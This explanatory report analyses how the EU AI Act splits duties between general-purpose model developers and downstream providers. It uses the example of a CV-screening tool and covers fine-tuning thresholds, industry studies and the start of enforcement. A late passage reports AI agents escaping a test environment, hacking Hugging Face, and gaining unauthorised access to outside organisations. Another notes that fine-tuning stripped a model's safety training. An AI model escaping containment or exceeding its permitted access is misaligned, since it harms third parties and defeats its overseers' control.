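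The firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that can require an outside body. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Act requires quality management to be proportionate to a company's size. Both rules date from 2024. The AI Omnibus mainly extends the simplified form to companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

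Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could set up the quality management system in a simplified way, so the firm, with ten employees, would not have qualified. The Omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies. The tool still has to meet the same standard, because providers must respect the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the supermarket must follow the firm's instructions, monitor the tool, and give the people who oversee it the necessary training, authority and support. The supermarket must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

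The supermarket also has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it uses the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives. Article 27 keeps the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that Parliament proposed, but requires it mainly of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess credit or insurance risks. An ordinary supermarket does not have to carry one out.

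Suppose the supermarket notices that the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. If the supermarket has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the national authority without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination caused by the tool would therefore be a serious incident, which the supermarket would have to report immediately.

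The firm must then correct the tool. If the model is the cause, the firm may be able to filter the output or switch models, but Article 53 does not oblige the developer to retrain the model it sold.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Under Article 25, a company takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
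- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer could easily fall under the third case without realizing it. Suppose the supermarket cancels its contract with the software firm and sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants. On a plausible reading, it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. The supermarket would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the obligations the ten-person firm had before.

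The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the supermarket. Since the 2026 amendment, this cooperation expressly includes providing, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

The maker can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The supermarket would then have to document and test a chatbot without any right under Article 25(2) to its maker's help. Read literally, the exception also cancels the rule that the maker stops being the provider, because it applies to all of Article 25(2). The drafters can hardly have meant that, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation.

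The exception resembles the one in the Council's Article 4c but is looser in that it has no condition about sufficient reasons to expect misuse. However, it covers much less, because it applies only to makers of AI systems. A developer that supplies only a model cannot use it to avoid Article 53 or the written agreement.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group alongside model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such category, and it does not specify when changing a model makes a company the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original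 model.

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes the developer's model on old job applications, using 10^21 FLOP:

- **Threshold:** 6 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Fine-tune as a share of the threshold:** 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^24) = 1/2,000, or 0.05%

The firm would have to use more than 2,000 times as much computation to become a model provider. If it fine-tunes through the developer's online interface, it may not count as the company that modified the model, because the developer may still control the weights.

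If the firm doesn't know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a fallback threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The firm's fine-tune is still only 3% of that. But the fallback is one-sixtieth of the threshold based on the model's actual training compute, so a company that fine-tuned the same model with 10^23 FLOP would count as a provider only if it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it. The FAQ's list of what downstream companies must receive does not include training compute. A company can estimate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, if it has both. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

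A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Compute is also a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning on a company's past hiring decisions could teach a model to prefer men while using very little compute. The firm in the example would still be responsible for that bias as the provider of a high-risk system. But if it released only the fine-tuned model, without building a product, it would have no duties as a model provider because the fine-tuning used too little compute to reach the threshold.

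The one-third rule still appears to apply. Mayer Brown (2026) mentions guidelines published on 18 July 2026, but probably means the existing ones, dated 18 July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, under a separate AI Office FAQ, a company's operational control over the resulting system matters as well as the extent of the modification.

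A company can become a model provider without training anything. Suppose an American developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes any use on the European market. If the software firm builds that model into its CV tool and sells the tool in the EU, then under the guidelines the firm counts as the provider of both the model and the system. It would then owe the Article 53 documentation and a summary of the training data.

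## Does the division of duties work in practice?

A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model can meet its own duties only if it learns enough about that model. Those duties don't apply until December 2027, so most of the evidence on whether companies can meet them comes from companies that are still preparing.

### What the maker of a hiring tool cannot find out

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked out what the provider of a hypothetical CV-screening tool would have to prove. They were university researchers in Pisa and development and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The tool extracts information from CVs, scores it against a job description and draws up a shortlist, leaving the final decision to a recruiter. It uses another company's language model as supplied, without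 fine-tuning.

The team broke down Articles 9 to 15, the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items. It then wrote 488 questions to help a provider collect evidence for them. For a sample of the questions, the researchers listed the evidence a provider could gather with any model and the extra evidence it could gather with an open one:

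| Question | With any model | Extra with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| What are the known risks to applicants? (Article 9) | Differences in scores between groups; tests with varied applicant profiles | Results on benchmark datasets |
| Which features of a candidate are supposed to predict performance? (Article 10) | The prompts used; tests that remove parts of a CV | Analysis of how much each feature counts inside the model |
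| How can recruiters interpret a score? (Article 14) | Explanations based on the tool's output | Explanations based on the model's internal representation of the text |
| Could faults in another company's system cause errors? (Article 15) | Version control, fallback procedures and monitoring | Internal tests that detect worse results after a model update |

The last column overstates the gap in places. A provider can run a benchmark on a closed model through the developer's online interface and repeat its tests after an update. But it cannot inspect the model's internals to find out why its tool scores women lower. This also affects rejected applicants, because Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation from the employer, who knows even less about the model than the tool's provider.

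The developer's documentation for the authorities includes some of the missing information, such as the training methods and the reasons for key design choices. Punzi and colleagues argue that companies building on the model need this documentation, rather than the shorter version they receive, to meet their own obligations.

The researchers find the Code of Practice insufficient mainly because its documentation form largely keeps the same split between what authorities and customers receive. Developers that don't sign the Code have broad discretion over how to show compliance, and both they and signatories can invoke trade secrets. A written agreement under Article 25 could secure more information, but the AI Office had not yet published its model contract terms when the researchers wrote.

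The study shows that the law leaves a gap, but it doesn't measure how often that gap causes trouble. The researchers reasoned from legal texts about one abstract system. They do not report asking a developer for documents and being refused, and they have yet to evaluate the checklist on a working recruitment tool. No applicants or civil-society groups took part. Intesa Sanpaolo also has an interest in the conclusion, since a bank that builds on other companies' models would benefit from more disclosure, though a large bank can probably negotiate for information that a ten-person firm would not get.

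### What companies report

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) examines companies' experience, drawing on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies, associations and civil-society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it.

Companies complained that the Act leaves responsibilities along the value chain unclear. A small legal-technology firm said it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk settings extremely difficult. BMW worried about companies that become model providers by fine-tuning, because some obligations, such as a copyright strategy, seemed to require knowledge that only the original developer has. The Commission's guidelines partly address this concern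 by limiting the fine-tuner's copyright policy to the data it added.

The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich said a provider cannot give its customer all the relevant information "because they don't know what I will use it for". A developer that has never worked in recruitment, for example, may not know which test results a recruiter needs. Fuller documentation would not solve this problem, which favours a duty to answer specific questions over a longer standard form.

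Not every company further down the chain wanted more rules for developers. Empion, a human resources company, objected to regulating the underlying technology. Its head of research compared this to regulating computers because somebody could write a ransom note on one. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had made a similar comparison between models and the programming language C. Yet Empion called the requirements it expected for its own systems "by no means unfeasible".

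Uncertainty has already affected contracts. Tiplu, a medical-software company, said that buyers now ask suppliers in tenders to promise that a product meets all legal requirements that may apply, now or in the future. A small supplier that signs such a clause takes on risks from a model it does not control. The study also found customers moving towards large vendors because they assumed those vendors were more compliant. The companies in the study attributed this shift to large vendors' greater resources for compliance, whereas France, Germany and Italy had feared in 2023 that exempting small developers would drive customers away from those developers.

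Fifteen interviews can show the kinds of problems companies expect, but not how common they are. The study's legal analysis better explains why a small firm might struggle. According to Hacker and colleagues, authorities can penalise a developer for failing to conclude an Article 25 agreement, but not for withholding the help it promised. The firm would have to sue, often in a foreign court, and a powerful developer might refuse to deal with the firm at all.

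They would remedy this by extending the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2), which covers only makers of AI systems, to developers whose models go into high-risk systems. They would also let a company that has modified a model run chosen inputs through the original. If both versions produced the same harmful output, the company could show that its changes were not the cause.

The AI Omnibus later added much of the help they had listed to Article 25(2), but did not extend the article to model developers. Their proposal would exempt developers that expressly prohibit high-risk uses, a weakness it shares with the Council's 2022 draft.

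### When the risk starts downstream

Better documentation does not help if the company building on a model makes it dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this problem in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. A company that modifies a model can add capabilities or weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another company's fine-tuning may undo that training. The developer's safety test results then no longer apply to the model people are using.

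In one cited experiment, researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models. A modification using far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold could therefore remove important safeguards.

Williams and colleagues compare three policies:

- **Regulate the companies that modify models.** Lawmakers could require them to test the modified model for dangerous capabilities or report incidents. This reaches the company that made the change, but such companies are numerous and varied, and may lack the access they need to assess the original model.
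- **Make the original developers limit the risk.** They could have to add safeguards or restrict certain modifications. This covers fewer and richer companies, but they cannot foresee every change and may block harmless ones. The regulator might also be unable to step in directly when the safeguards fail.
- **Add no new duties.** Governments could clarify how liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This keeps regulation narrow but may not reduce the risk enough.

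They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, then adding targeted rules for downstream companies if those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense when customers use a model through an online interface, because the developer can monitor and restrict fine-tuning. It works less well for open models, because the developer loses control once anyone can download the weights. The risk of losing the open-source exemption also discourages the developer from restricting use in its licence.

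Agents make the compute threshold even less useful. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A company can build one by scaffolding a model, or surrounding it with software that supplies tools and instructions. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as a modification, but it may involve no training and so use none of the compute that the threshold measures. A company could therefore give a model abilities that its developer never tested, and still not become a model provider. On 16 November, the AI Act Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

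### The Commission starts enforcing the model rules

Model developers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

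The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes that the Office expects developers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so this account comes from the side of the companies that had to answer the requests.

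Article 89(2) also lets downstream providers, the companies that build on models, complain to the Commission that a developer has breached Articles 53 to 55, for example by failing to supply the required documentation. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. The Commission published these instructions on 31 July, before its powers took effect, and they include no figures on how often the channel is used. Because the Commission treats complaints as confidential, outsiders may not hear of individual cases.

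The channel is cheaper for a small firm than going to court, but it covers only the rules for GPAI models, so a firm probably cannot use it to enforce an Article 25 agreement. The firm must also identify itself. Although the Commission promises confidentiality, a developer might easily guess who had complained about a particular missing document, and a firm that depends on that developer's model may prefer to stay quiet.

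The AI Office may also have more urgent concerns than missing documentation. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it was expected to start with priorities such as safety and security. Its most prominent cases involve both. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

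Uuk notes that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

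These incidents challenge the three governments' 2023 premise that the risks lie in how people apply AI. The models did harm during testing, before any customer could decide how to use them, and rules for high-risk applications would not have covered the incidents. The Act's rules for models may not cover them either, because the Act exempts research activities and some lawyers argue that this includes testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If these lawyers are right, a developer could have extensive duties for a model on the market but none under the Act for an accident while testing its successor.

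The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030. Uuk reports that Pour Demain, The Future Society and others have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission would have to rely largely on developers to report whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

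### The application rules wait

While the Commission was gaining powers over model developers, lawmakers postponed the main rules for applications. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that providers can follow.

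As a result, the Commission can enforce binding rules on models while the main rules on applications do not yet apply. Only the bans on certain practices and some transparency duties already apply to applications. France, Germany and Italy had proposed the opposite in 2023, with law for applications and self-regulation for models. The reversal is temporary. It happened because the standards for applications were late, while model developers already had the Code of Practice to follow, rather than because lawmakers decided that models matter more.

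Because of the delay, the Act does not require a recruitment tool's provider to test it for bias, or the employer to monitor it, until December 2027. Article 53 does not require the model's developer to look for bias either. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but it does not give them the logs and documentation that could help them prove a case.

In 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted outside assessment of very large models. In 2025, it told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's risk-based framework gave small companies legal certainty, but it wanted enforcement to wait until standards and sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, were "fully in place". It broadly got the delay it asked for. The Alliance also saw a conflict between the Act and EU data-protection law, because checking a tool for discrimination can require sensitive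 data that companies may not be free to use.

Civil-society groups in the same study opposed a general delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and warned that a formal moratorium would prevent them from acting on even deliberate and very serious violations. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights group, suggested sparing only small and medium-sized companies from strict enforcement for two years. That would have addressed much of DIGITAL SME's concern while holding large providers to the original date, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for companies of every size.
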